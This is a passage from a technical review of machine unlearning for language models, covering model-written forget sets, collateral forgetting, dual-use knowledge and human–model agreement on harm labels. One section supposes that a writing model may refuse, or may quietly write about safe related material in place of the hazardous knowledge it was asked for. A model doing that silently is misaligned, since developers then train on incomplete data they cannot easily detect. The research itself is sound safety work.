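The result is compatible with the work on sentence form, because Wang and colleagues (not the group that studied chains of Harry Potter facts) rewrote research texts that had no single template to begin with, and the scores were measured before any further training. A faithful rewrite also keeps the technical terms. Models unlearned with RMU can react to those terms alone, so their WMDP scores might hide real differences between the originals and the rewrites.

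### Should the target model write the set?

If invented facts do damage, the target model seems like the natural choice to write the forget data, because another writer may know things the target never learned. Zhu and colleagues tested this by having three models write textbook sets and using each set on two target models. The table gives percent accuracy after representation rerouting. The biology questions come from WMDP, and guessing would score about 25% on both tests.

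| Writer | Mistral, biology | Llama3, biology | Mistral, Harry Potter | Llama3, Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.8 | 37.7 | 27.1 | 25.5 |
| Mistral | 27.2 | 44.7 | 24.7 | 24.1 |
| Llama3 | 49.4 | 53.1 | 24.5 | 25.2 |

In biology, Mistral forgot most with its own text, but Llama3 forgot least with its own. Llama3's biology set was the weakest for both targets, so the problem seems to lie in the text rather than in the pairing of writer and target. On Harry Potter, the choice of writer made almost no difference. These results come from one unlearning method and one set per writer, so they cannot establish a general ranking, but they do count against a rule that the target model should always write its own forget data.

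Xu and colleagues nevertheless give a mathematical argument for that rule. Let *p<sub>f</sub>* be the distribution of the training texts that the model should forget, and *q* the distribution of the synthetic texts. The ideal update follows the average gradient over *p<sub>f</sub>*, which they write as *g<sub>f</sub>*, while the actual update follows the average gradient over *q*. If similar texts always have similar gradients, the difference between the two updates has an upper limit:

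$$\lVert g(q) - g_f \rVert \;\le\; L \cdot W_1(q,\, p_f)$$

Here *W*<sub>1</sub> is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance the texts in one distribution must be moved to turn it into the other. *L* limits how fast the gradient can change from one text to another. Xu and colleagues then assume that text written by the target model is closer to *p<sub>f</sub>* than text written by an outside model, because the target learned from the texts in question. They conclude that the target's own text gives the better update.

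Neither step is well supported. The assumption about distance takes for granted most of what has to be shown. A chat model's output can differ considerably from the documents it learned from, and it may leave out the rare ones altogether.

Even if the assumption holds, the conclusion does not follow, because a smaller upper bound on the error does not guarantee a smaller error. Suppose *L* is 1, the target's text is at a distance of 2, and the outsider's is at a distance of 3. The errors can then be at most 2 and 3, so the target's error could be 1.8 and the outsider's 0.5.

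Xu and colleagues also compared forget sets about Harry Potter written by three models. They measured the distance from the centre of each set to the centre of the domain's keyword, after reducing the embeddings to two dimensions. The target model's set was closest, at 14.9, followed by Llama-3-8B's at 18.0 and Qwen2.5-14B's at 19.7. However, the target had an unusual advantage because it was a benchmark model that other researchers had trained on the novels. Its distance also had a standard deviation of 2.8 across random seeds, nearly as large as its lead over Llama-3-8B.

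They did not report how much the model forgot with each writer's text, and a set's distance from the keyword's centre is a poor guide to forgetting. In biology, the expert-made and keyword sets were about equally far from that centre, at 44.4 and 44.1. Yet under RMU, the expert-made set lowered Llama3's accuracy nearly to chance, while the keyword set hardly changed it.

Xie and colleagues found earlier that self-written data did less collateral damage than public data. Their finding is stronger evidence because they matched the amount of forgetting. But they compared self-written data with existing datasets, so the finding does not show that the target model writes better forget data than another model would. In their coding task, the source of the data mattered little. The model's success rate on programming problems fell from 69.3% to 0.3% with the full method and self-written solutions,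 and to 1.9% with a single subtraction based on public solutions. Its mathematics score was 65% in both cases.

Text written by an outside model probably contains different errors from text written by the target model. An outside model can add facts the target never learned, while the target can omit facts it has learned. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may degrade where the target's knowledge is weak, and suggest giving the model some examples from the domain, though this requires more human work. No study has counted both kinds of error for the same subject and target.

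### Safety training and missing material

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, and these models also write the forget sets. This hardly matters when the topic is Harry Potter, but when it is biosecurity, the passages a forget set needs most are the ones the model has learned not to write.

None of these studies measured how often the writing model refused, or whether it wrote less about the more dangerous parts of a subject. The most suggestive evidence that either happened is the weakness of Llama3's biology text. Before unlearning, Llama3 answered more of the hazardous biology questions correctly than Mistral did (71.0% against 67.5%), so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the weakness. Its Harry Potter text worked as well as any other. Caution about biosecurity would produce this pattern, but so would a general weakness at writing detailed technical text,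 and Zhu and colleagues did not investigate the cause. Llama3 also wrote BiForget's biology set, which worked much better, but the procedures and unlearning methods differ too much to isolate an effect of refusals.

The printed samples of GPT-4o-mini's text are harmless. One biosecurity passage recommends including local communities and indigenous peoples in decisions, and a cybersecurity passage explains how a team studies its records after an incident. This could be a result of safety training or of the pipeline, which is designed to produce accessible textbook chapters, including some for young readers. Two samples per subject are also weak evidence about the other 20,000 sentences in each set.

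If the model refuses to write about a topic and the program discards the refusal, that topic is missing from the forget set. If the program keeps the refusal, it becomes text to forget, and training could make the model less likely to refuse in future. The published descriptions of the textbook pipeline and BiForget mention no step that removes refusals, though the textbook pipeline's preference for long sentences may drop some of them.

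A model might also write about safe, related material instead of the hazardous knowledge, such as vaccination policy or laboratory regulations. This would be harder to notice, because the text would be fluent, true and on the subject. The update would then target knowledge that the developer probably wanted to keep.

The same problem could arise with requests about people. A model may have learned someone's home address from its training data and also learned to withhold private addresses. If so, the model would leave the address out when it lists what it knows about the person, however often the program repeats the prompt.

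## How far does forgetting spread past the intended boundary?

Unlearning usually damages some knowledge that nobody asked the model to forget, and the damage tends to be worst for knowledge close to the target. A better forget set solves only part of the problem, because the retain set and the update method also affect how far the forgetting spreads. Even when researchers trained on the exact passages they wanted to suppress, models lost most of what they could recite from other works.

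### Why an exact list still has a blurred edge

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, explain the spread with a case simple enough to solve on paper. A linear regression model has learned from many data points, and a developer wants to remove exactly one of them, *x<sub>f</sub>*, so there is no doubt about what belongs on the list. The developer runs gradient ascent on that point. Compared with a model retrained without it, the extra error on any other point *x<sub>q</sub>* is approximately

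$$\text{extra error}(x_q) \approx c\,\sigma^2\,\langle x_q,\, x_f\rangle^2$$

where σ² is the noise in the data and *c* depends on the deleted point and on how long the ascent runs. If every point has length 1, the inner product measures similarity. A point with a similarity of 0.8 to the deleted one then suffers 16 times as much extra error as a point with a similarity of 0.2. The update can remove the deleted point only by changing weights that other points also use, and similar points depend on those weights most.

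Dolgova and Stich saw the same pattern in a classifier of handwritten digits. After it unlearned the digit 9, the digits with internal representations closest to those of 9 lost the most accuracy relative to retraining.

Training on retained data repairs only part of the damage. For a related method, which gives the deleted examples random labels, adding the whole retain set can provably make the model match a retrained one on the retained examples, but new cases that resemble the deleted ones can still come out wrong. This matters for language models because a retain set can hold only a small sample of what users will ask. Kim and colleagues found that trying to remove facts the model never learned can add to the damage, but the spread occurs even when every item on the forget list is correct.

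In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured the spread in two language models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, ten sets for each of ten topics. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages from the same topic and 2.4-fold on passages from other topics. The increases followed the same order for both models and all three update methods, but their size varied widely. NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity on the forget set by at most 65%.

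Perplexity can make the loss look larger than it is. On multiple-choice questions about the passages, the same Llama model's accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. By this measure, unlearning affected passages on the same topic only slightly more than passages on unrelated topics. Gradient ascent uses no retain set, so these losses are close to a worst case.

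Su and colleagues could also predict much of the damage before any unlearning. They trained regression models on features of the texts, such as the distance between the average embeddings of the forget set and the test set. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best model explained 71% of the variation in relative damage for a topic that was not in its training data. A developer could use a similar check to reject a risky model-written forget set before training on it.

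### Ordinary biology after biosecurity unlearning

When Zhu and colleagues compared expert-made and model-written sets, they included two MMLU subjects close to biosecurity, college biology and college medicine. The table shows percentage accuracy under representation rerouting for both subjects and for WMDP's hazardous biology questions.

| Forget set | Llama3, hazardous | Llama3, college biology | Llama3, college medicine | Mistral, hazardous | Mistral, college biology | Mistral, college medicine |
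|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.0 | 74.3 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 72.9 | 57.8 |
| Expert-made | 29.2 | 57.6 | 43.0 | 28.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 |
| Textbook | 37.7 | 73.4 | 59.9 | 31.8 | 56.7 | 46.8 |
| Filtered | 26.8 | 29.4 | 27.6 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| Keyword | 67.2 | 74.8 | 62.4 | 37.5 | 67.8 | 57.8 |

On Llama3, the textbook set barely changed the model's college biology score, while the expert set lowered it by 17 points. This is partly because the textbook set also produced less forgetting. But it lowered accuracy on hazardous knowledge by about 80% as much as the expert set did, with about 5% of the damage to college biology. Weaker forgetting could explain such a gap only if the last few points of forgetting did by far the most damage.

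The result reverses with Mistral, where the expert set produced more forgetting than the textbook set and did much less damage to both neighbouring subjects. The forget sets, update method and Wikipedia retain text were the same for both models, so neither forget set causes a fixed amount of collateral damage. The training settings may explain some of the reversal, because Zhu and colleagues chose them separately for each combination, using a score that did not single out college biology.

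Unlearning with the filtered set lowered both models' accuracy on college biology to near chance. On Mistral, it hurt ordinary biology more than hazardous biology. The forgetting matched the scope of the broad word "Biology" that had guided the filtering.

The two models' college scores for RMU seem to be swapped, like their MMLU scores. If so, the expert set lowered Llama3's college medicine score from 63.0% to 44.3% and the textbook set lowered it to 53.6%, while neither changed Mistral's by more than a point. With ELM, the textbook set lowered college biology scores more than the expert set did on both models.

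Such losses can be hard to see in a broad test score. After Llama3 unlearned cybersecurity by rerouting, its score on MMLU's computer security questions fell from 77.0% to 22.7% with the expert set and to 35.0% with the textbook set. Its score on MMLU as a whole fell only from 63.8% to 63.3% in both cases. Some of the computer security loss may have been intended, since the subject overlaps heavily with cybersecurity, but a developer who checked only the overall score would not know about it.

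### Suppressing fifty songs and books

CleanSlate, the benchmark from Jha and colleagues' study of songs and books, tests what happens as the forget set gets closer to the exact target. It contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, most of them from Project Gutenberg. In a typical request, a model must stop reciting 50 of these works but still be able to recite the others and answer factual questions about all the works.

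Search programs, not a model, assembled the forget sets. They looked for each work's "corpus footprint", Jha and colleagues' term for all the scattered text that may help a model recite the work. Footprints can form quickly. Morgan Wallen's song "Smile" came out on 31 December 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 already contained all of its lyrics in passages of at least 50 words, some of which appeared more than 10,000 times. In a smaller collection, the search returned a median of 119 documents per work and 45,338 for one work.

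To measure recitation, a program gives the model 100 characters of a work and calculates the probability that the model will produce exactly the next 100. The passage counts as reproducible if that probability is at least one in a thousand.

One set of experiments used BM25, a standard keyword search, with a simplified form of NPO as the update. On average across six models, the number of reproducible passages fell by 21.4% in the requested works and by 23.4% in the others. Two other search set-ups gave similar results. The results varied widely between models. Olmo-3-32B lost 43.1% of the passages from the requested works and 30.8% of those from the others, whereas Llama-3.1-8B lost 28.9% and 51.2%. For Llama, this amounted to about 170 passages from the requested works and about 5,700 from the others.

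These percentages may overstate how much the update affected the other works. The requested works come from those each model recites best, while most other works have few reproducible passages. If many of those passages are just above the one-in-a-thousand threshold, a small overall drop in probability would push them below it.

The most important result is that forget sets built from the test passages themselves also suppressed most of the passages in other works. Retrieval errors cannot explain this. Other songs lost 99.5% of their reproducible passages, compared with 66.9% for other books, probably because songs share more stock phrases and repeated lines. The models' scores on six general tests also fell by an average of 5.5 points.

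Factual knowledge mostly declined less than recitation did. Accuracy on questions about the works' contents, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep, fell by 6.5 points on average with the exact passages. Qwen3-8B was an exception, losing 21.9 points from a starting score of about 35%.

The update method affected what else the models lost. On three of the models, the simplified NPO and UNDIAL both suppressed about 84% of the other passages when given the same exact list. The simplified NPO lowered scores on the general tests by an average of 5.1 points, while UNDIAL did not lower them.

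The percentages do not carry over to model-written sets for biosecurity, because reciting a chorus is very different from knowing a subject. But forgetting would probably still spread beyond a model-written set with perfect coverage and precision, because the update would change weights that the model also uses for other things. However, every run in these experiments used the same 1,646 Wikipedia passages as its retain set, so the training never directly protected other songs. A retain set full of other lyrics might have saved many of them.

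### Protecting the right neighbours

A retain set specifies what the model should keep. Knowledge covered by neither the forget set nor the retain set, such as facts about vaccines when the retain set is general Wikipedia text, may or may not survive, depending on how the update spreads. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* points out that a developer often cannot obtain the complete retain set because of storage, privacy or access limits. The paper approximates one with general text plus text close to the target, such as harmless academic papers for WMDP.

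*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of neighbour that a forgotten subject can have, using the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi as its example. Direct neighbours are directly connected to him. Indirect neighbours, such as other Italian humanists, resemble him but aren't linked to him. Syntactic neighbours share only the form of a question, so unlearning "When was Benedetto Varchi born?" may damage the model's answer to "When was Donald Trump born?" A retain set chosen by subject alone would leave out questions like the one about Trump.

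Xu, Qu and colleagues, a different group from the makers of BiForget, tested a way of concentrating protection near the boundary. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), they found that the retained items closest to the forget set in the model's internal representations lost the most. Their method, KARU, therefore ranks the *N* retained items by closeness and samples each one in proportion to

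$$w = 1 + \beta\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\text{rank}}{\alpha N}\right)$$

Here α is the share of items that get extra weight, and β sets how much extra weight the closest ones get. On RWKU's famous people, the extra weighting raised Llama3's score on neighbouring knowledge from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while the amount of forgetting hardly changed. The score before unlearning was 87.6, so most of the loss remained.

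Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, leave the original model's weights unchanged and correct its predictions as it generates text. They train one small assistant model on the forget set and the retained examples closest to it, and a second on those retained examples only. They then subtract the first assistant's word scores from the original model's and add the second's. On TOFU, this matched or beat methods that use the full retain set, with a ninth as many retained examples, which suggests that a few closely related examples can replace a large general set.

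But retained text can also be too similar to the text the model is meant to forget. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) replaced the Wikipedia text with WMDP's own retain sets, which come from the same sources as its forget sets. A variant of RMU then hardly made the model forget. Single-word overlap between the two sets averaged 20.8% for biology and 27.5% for cybersecurity, so the training was probably pushing the same terms in opposite directions. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) found a milder effect on TOFU data, where its estimate of unlearning difficulty was about 50% higher when the forget and retain data were similar in meaning.

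If a model writes both the forget set and the retain set, one misunderstanding can distort both. A model that counts vaccine development as part of biosecurity would put it in the forget set and also leave it out of the retain set, where including it could have offset the error.

### Where the update sends the model

Two updates can use the same data and remove the same amount of hazardous knowledge, yet differ greatly in the damage they do outside it. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show this in *RA²* by placing harmless MMLU questions directly after a WMDP question and scoring only the answer to the harmless question. The results below are percentages for Zephyr-7B, and guessing would score about 25%.

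| Model | Hazardous biology | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| After RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| After RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 42.2 |

The two unlearned models perform equally well on ordinary MMLU. But after a hazardous question, the RMU model does little better than guessing on questions it could otherwise answer. In one example, it correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced "This is a saaaa" when the same question followed a preface about biosecurity. This fits the earlier finding that a single term from WMDP's texts can disrupt an RMU model.

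RMU pushes activations on forget texts in a random direction, while RA² pulls them towards activations that the model produces on retain texts, which its later layers can still process. When Ling and colleagues pushed activations away from the retain activations instead and kept the rest of the method, accuracy on hazardous questions was about the same (29.5% against 29.3%), but the score after a WMDP question fell from 43.0% to 24.0%. When they kept the pull but removed the term that protects retained text, the ordinary MMLU score fell to 26.8%.

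A developer may not care much whether a model can answer a botany question right after one about pathogens, but a biosecurity officer or medical student might well mix such questions in one conversation.

### Erased concepts in image models

Erasing a concept from a text-to-image model can damage neighbouring concepts and also miss part of the target. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "red car" also affects pictures of a red bus, while erasing "car" fails to erase "red car". Erasing several subtypes one after another removed the general concept more effectively than erasing them all together or erasing only the general concept. This offers some support for breaking a subject into parts, as the textbook pipeline does, although that pipeline does not unlearn the parts in sequence.

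Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Erasing More Than Intended?* that erasure degrades a model's pictures of concepts that nobody targeted. In a preprint of the paper, they attribute this to entanglement between concepts, including those that look alike or have related meanings.

In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) attribute much of the damage to methods that don't separate the features that identify the target from the visual structure it shares with other things. Removing a celebrity's face this way also removes some of what the model uses to draw faces in general. Their method uses a small bank of concepts to preserve and a single parameter to balance erasing against preserving.

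The parallel with language models has limits, because anyone can see that a red car and a red bus share a colour, while the structure that a dangerous protocol shares with an ordinary one is harder to identify. Still, the remedy resembles the work on retain sets, since both need someone to name the neighbouring concepts worth keeping.

### Knowledge with two uses

Better retain data and better updates can reduce accidental damage, but they cannot help when the same fact serves both a harmful and a legitimate purpose. For example, a gene therapist and someone planning an attack could use the same explanation of how a viral vector enters a cell. A forget set can include or omit that explanation, but it cannot remove the attacker's use of it while keeping the therapist's.

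Cong and colleagues give a way to calculate the cost of trying. Take a set of answers that the developer wants to suppress for some question. Let ρ be the total probability those answers would have in a model trained only on the retained data, and let α be the most that the unlearning method allows them. If α is smaller than ρ, the distance between the unlearned model's predictions and those of the ideal model is at least

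$$\text{distance} \;\ge\; \rho - \alpha$$

where the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. Suppose the question is about viral vectors, and the retained papers on gene therapy would support the unwanted answers with a probability of 0.30. A method that caps them at 0.05 is then wrong by at least 0.25, however well it works otherwise. Suppressing only the exact wording from the forget set avoids this error but leaves paraphrases available.

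The developer could move the gene therapy papers into the forget set, which would lower ρ and remove the conflict from the mathematics. The model would then lose that knowledge for medical uses too. A model could instead decide whether to answer based on the user's stated purpose, but it would have to keep the knowledge, and users can lie.

A harmful plan usually requires several pieces of knowledge, so a developer could partly solve this problem by removing the piece with the least legitimate value and leaving the rest, much as the minimum cut did for facts about the Weasleys. The developer would have to judge which pieces a plan requires and how valuable each is to everyone else, and people will disagree about both.

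Dual use does not explain every loss in medicine, however. Under rerouting, the expert set brought Llama3 and Mistral to almost the same score on hazardous biology, 29.2% and 28.0%, but Llama3 lost 20 points in college medicine while Mistral lost one. If forgetting the hazardous material necessarily removed that much medical knowledge, Mistral should have lost about as much as Llama3.

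## Do model-written sets match what people meant?

No published study appears to have asked the people who want a subject forgotten whether a model-written forget set matches what they meant. Researchers have mostly relied on other models' judgements and on distances between embeddings, which measure how close a text is to the subject's name. Work on content moderation suggests that models usually agree with people about clearly harmful material but less often about borderline cases.

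### What would count as evidence

In a direct test, biosecurity experts would state what they want removed and what they want kept, with examples near the boundary, before a model writes anything. They would then label items from several forget sets without knowing where each item came from. Each set's precision would be the share of its items that they label as within the intended scope. To measure coverage, other experts would list knowledge within that scope and check how much of it each set contains.

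The test would also need a second panel, because experts disagree. If two experts agree on only 80% of borderline items, a model that matches one of them on 78% does about as well as a person would, but if they agree on 98%, the model does poorly.

Jha and colleagues come closest to working in this order in their work on songs and books. They first specified that a model should stop reciting a work but keep its knowledge of the author, plot, genre and cultural context. They then judged each forget set by whether the resulting model behaved that way. A program can check this specification because a passage either matches the lyrics or does not. But the researchers wrote the specification themselves, without a songwriter or publisher, and they used search programs rather than a language model to assemble the forget sets.

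### The threat model behind WMDP

WMDP includes an unusually detailed public statement of what experts want a model to forget. For biology, Li and colleagues describe weapon development as a chain of stages from the first idea through design, building and testing to release. With advice from outside biosecurity experts, they looked for dual-use knowledge along this chain, focusing on agents that could cause a pandemic. For cybersecurity, they followed four stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a computer after breaking in.

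Li and colleagues also sorted knowledge by hazard. General biology is at the safe end and should stay in the model. Instructions for weapons are at the other end and are too dangerous to put in a public benchmark. WMDP covers the level in between, such as expert-level virology, and the researchers expect that removing it will also remove much of the most dangerous knowledge.

The benchmark's developers withheld 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information. Models scored about the same on these questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is fairly good evidence that the unlearning matched what people meant, because they set these questions aside for being dangerous, not for resembling the forget set. But the withheld questions came from the same writing process as the public ones, so any hazard the developers overlooked is probably missing from both.

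A threat model also determines how much weight each part of a subject gets. In the first release, 1,455 of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions (65%) concern finding vulnerabilities and building tools to exploit them, and only 21 concern gathering information about a target. Li and colleagues explain that building such a tool is often the hardest part of an attack, and that much less skilled people can use it once somebody has packaged it. The textbook pipeline gives every subdomain equal weight, so even if GPT-4o-mini named all the right subdomains, the set would not reflect which ones matter most.

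The experts' account is also incomplete. Li and colleagues say that they could not publicly list every area of dual-use biology, so a reader cannot tell whether they left out an area because they considered it harmless or too dangerous to name. Almost a quarter of the biology questions in the first release (345 of 1,520) concern viral vectors, so a gene therapist could object to a large part of the boundary. The benchmark also shrank from 4,157 questions in the first release to 3,668 in the published version.

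WMDP's forget sets are a step further from the threat model. The biology set includes the papers that the experts used to write the questions, so it reflects their choice of sources as well as their view of the danger. For cybersecurity, the language model Mixtral-8x7B rated the GitHub passages from 0 to 10 for offensive technical detail, and Li and colleagues kept those that scored at least 9. A model's ratings therefore determined which passages entered even this "expert-made" set, although people wrote the criterion. The criterion excluded general material about hacking, including textbooks, unless the text itself gave enough detail to act on. Much of the textbook pipeline's output, such as the passage on how a team studies its records after an incident, would probably fail this criterion.

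A stated scope also lets researchers recognise a mistake. After Li and colleagues made Zephyr-7B forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, its score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. They counted this as removing too much because they wanted the model to keep introductory virology. If a developer supplies only the word "biosecurity", nobody can tell whether the same loss is a mistake.

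### Asking other models which text is more relevant

Zhu and colleagues expected forget sets to work better the more closely they fit the target domain. To measure this, they drew 5,000 random samples from the textbook set and from each other set, and cut each sample to 200 words. Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2-VL-72B, then judged which text in each pair was more relevant to the domain. Both usually chose the textbook sample. The only exceptions were in cybersecurity, where Qwen2 more often chose samples from the expert-made and keyword sets.

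This is reasonable evidence that the textbook sets are about their subjects, since it would have exposed a set that had drifted off topic. But a text can be relevant to biosecurity without being something people want removed. Most experts would want a model to keep an introduction to laboratory regulation, for example, even though it is plainly about biosecurity. A page from a virology paper, meanwhile, may describe something dangerous without ever using the word "biosecurity".

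Both graders are language models and may make the same mistakes as GPT-4o-mini about what the subject includes. Comparing pairs also doesn't measure how much of the subject a set covers, so a set of 20,000 rewordings of one highly relevant sentence would win nearly every comparison.

The verdicts did not reliably predict unlearning results either. In biology, both graders preferred the textbook set to the expert-made one, although the expert-made set usually had higher utility. In cybersecurity, the two sets that Qwen2 preferred both had lower average utility than the textbook set. The graders' rankings did match utility for the filtered and keyword sets in biology, which were below the textbook set on both.

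### Distance from the concept's name

Xu and colleagues, who created BiForget, object that judgements by language models can be biased, so they instead measured how far a set is from the domain's keyword. They sampled 1,000 texts, turned them into embeddings and kept only the nearest ones (200 in their plots). They then used t-SNE, which draws complex data on a flat map, and measured the distance on the map between the centre of these texts and the centre for the keyword. As a check, they calculated cosine similarity in the original embedding space, where a higher number means a closer match.

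| Forget set | Biology, distance | Biology, similarity | Cybersecurity, distance | Cybersecurity, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-made | 44.4 | 0.52 | 9.0 | 0.80 |
| BiForget | 19.9 | 0.77 | 49.4 | 0.76 |
| Textbook | 29.7 | 0.69 | 63.4 | 0.72 |
| Keyword | 44.1 | 0.68 | 84.3 | 0.60 |
| Filtered | 37.0 | 0.52 | 57.1 | 0.65 |

These distances probably measure vocabulary in part. If they measured how well a set matches what people meant, they would imply that Llama3 understood biosecurity better than the experts did, but cybersecurity less well. Research papers name particular viruses and techniques and may never use the word "biosecurity", whereas the expert-made cybersecurity set came from a search for the field's own terms. Vocabulary does not explain everything in the table, because the keyword set for cybersecurity, which GPT-4o-mini wrote after a prompt about the subject,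 is the furthest away.

The measure also rewards typical items. Suppose a concept's name is at 0 on a line, and experts want to remove four pieces of knowledge at 1, 1, 1 and 9. The item at 9 might be an ordinary storage method that a dangerous plan depends on. A set with all four has its centre at 3, but leaving out the storage method moves the centre to 1, which scores better. If the calculation keeps only the three nearest items, both sets score 1, so including the storage method makes no difference. Irrelevant items can be ignored in the same way. A set that is four-fifths gardening advice could still score well if the calculation keeps only its nearest fifth.

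The sizes of the gaps on the map also need caution, because t-SNE tends to keep close neighbours together but can stretch or shrink longer distances. On the map, the expert-made cybersecurity set is more than five times as close to the keyword as BiForget's, yet their similarities to the keyword in the original space are 0.80 and 0.76. In biology, the expert-made and keyword sets look equally distant on the map but have similarities of 0.52 and 0.68. The gap between BiForget and the expert-made biology set appears in both measures, and it is well above the variation between random seeds, which had a standard deviation of about 9 for each set. BiForget's biology text is therefore closer to the word "biosecurity", but whether that is desirable depends on what the experts wanted.

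### How far people agree about harm

Asking people directly would be better, but they would not all give the same answer. In the standard demonstration, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States rated 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Removing careless raters left 104 ratings per conversation. A specialist in online safety also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label.

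The specialists' label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of the conversations. The specialists chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in only 4%. A developer who set the boundary by majority vote would leave out much of what the specialists considered unsafe.

The specialists may still be wrong. They also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied company policies that the public does not share. Many of the conversations were about race, politics or gender, and people may agree more about weapons than about these topics. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate sincere differences of opinion from mistakes.

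Later studies often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two raters would get by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of items on which the raters agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

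Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, measured how well people agreed on deliberately difficult prompts, which a classifier had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. People rated the prompts on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful, and most disagreements were between neighbouring points. When the researchers reduced the scale to safe or harmful, kappa was 0.55. The new labels matched the original dataset's labels for only 72% of the prompts.

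Better instructions can address only some of the reasons people disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement: raters misapply the instructions, the instructions leave a case open, or raters hold different values. Its examples come from language models acting as raters, but the same distinction fits people. A clearer definition of biosecurity could settle an open case, but it would not resolve a disagreement between a gene therapist and a biosecurity officer who value the same knowledge differently.

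Two doctoral researchers in computer science labelled harmful text for *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), and they sometimes disagreed because one of them did not know an obscure harmful term. This is a reason to let a model help define the boundary, since people cannot ask for the removal of a hazard they have never heard of, and a model has read far more widely than any one expert.

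### How well models match people

Recent models match human labels well on random samples. GPT-5.2 and human raters agreed on 97 of 100 responses in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026). In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual safety labels for 269 of 300 everyday conversations with images. That comparison included a case-by-case review of the disagreements, which may have raised the agreement a little.

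Models can agree with people as often as people agree with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had two models and three people rate the severity of harm in 80 examples on a scale from 1 to 5. For the models' written reasoning, a model and a person gave the same rating 84.7% of the time, while two people did so 80.9% of the time. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a mismatch between a model and a person isn't always the model's error.

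Agreement falls when the category is less clear. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a study of South Asian languages, kappa between human raters and GPT-4o, now an old model, was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.61 for political manipulation and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. The last figure is about the level that people reached with each other on Ferrao and colleagues' difficult prompts, but the two studies used different material, so this does not show that GPT-4o was as good as a person.

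Ferrao and colleagues also tested more directly whether a model can tell what people meant. For each difficult prompt, people wrote one sentence describing what the user was trying to achieve. Two people's sentences had an average similarity of 0.62, while sentences by Llama-3.1-8B had an average similarity of 0.50 to the human ones. In a separate check, a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, judged whether a generated description was faithful to the human one. It agreed with an expert on 74 of 100 cases, and a second person agreed with the expert on 80. Llama is small by current standards, but its result illustrates how a model can describe someone's purpose fluently and still get it wrong.

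The direction of a model's mistakes matters for a forget set as much as their number. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a model's labels for 500 responses with those of human raters who did not know the model's labels.

| | Model chose "safe" | Model chose "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| People chose "safe" | 271 | 43 |
| People chose "unsafe" | 3 | 183 |

The model and the human labels agreed on 454 of 500 responses, or 90.8%. Chance would give about 51.2%, so kappa is (0.908 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512), or 0.81. But in 43 of the 46 mistakes, the model flagged a harmless response because its topic was sensitive. If a developer used this model to select texts for a forget set from the same material, the set would include 98% of what people considered unsafe, but 19% of it would be harmless. Texts that mention a dangerous subject without giving dangerous information very often contain the related knowledge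 that a developer wants to keep.

Using a different model as the judge can change the concept's boundary. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three models built to detect unsafe content and found kappas of 0.66, 0.48 and 0.47 between the pairs. One of them, ShieldGemma, flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks than the other two but more about chemical weapons and explosives. A developer who relied on ShieldGemma would get a narrow definition of the first hazard and a broad definition of the others without having chosen either. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tested six general models on about 350 prompts and also found that results varied by category. The models identified violent content more reliably than unsafe financial advice. The study had no human labels, so it measured the models' consistency but not their accuracy.

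### People write the rules and a model fills them in

People can also define the boundary themselves and have a model write only the examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the AI company Anthropic did this for classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. The developers start with a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the restricted list includes acquiring restricted chemicals. When the threats they want to guard against change, the developers edit the list and generate new data.

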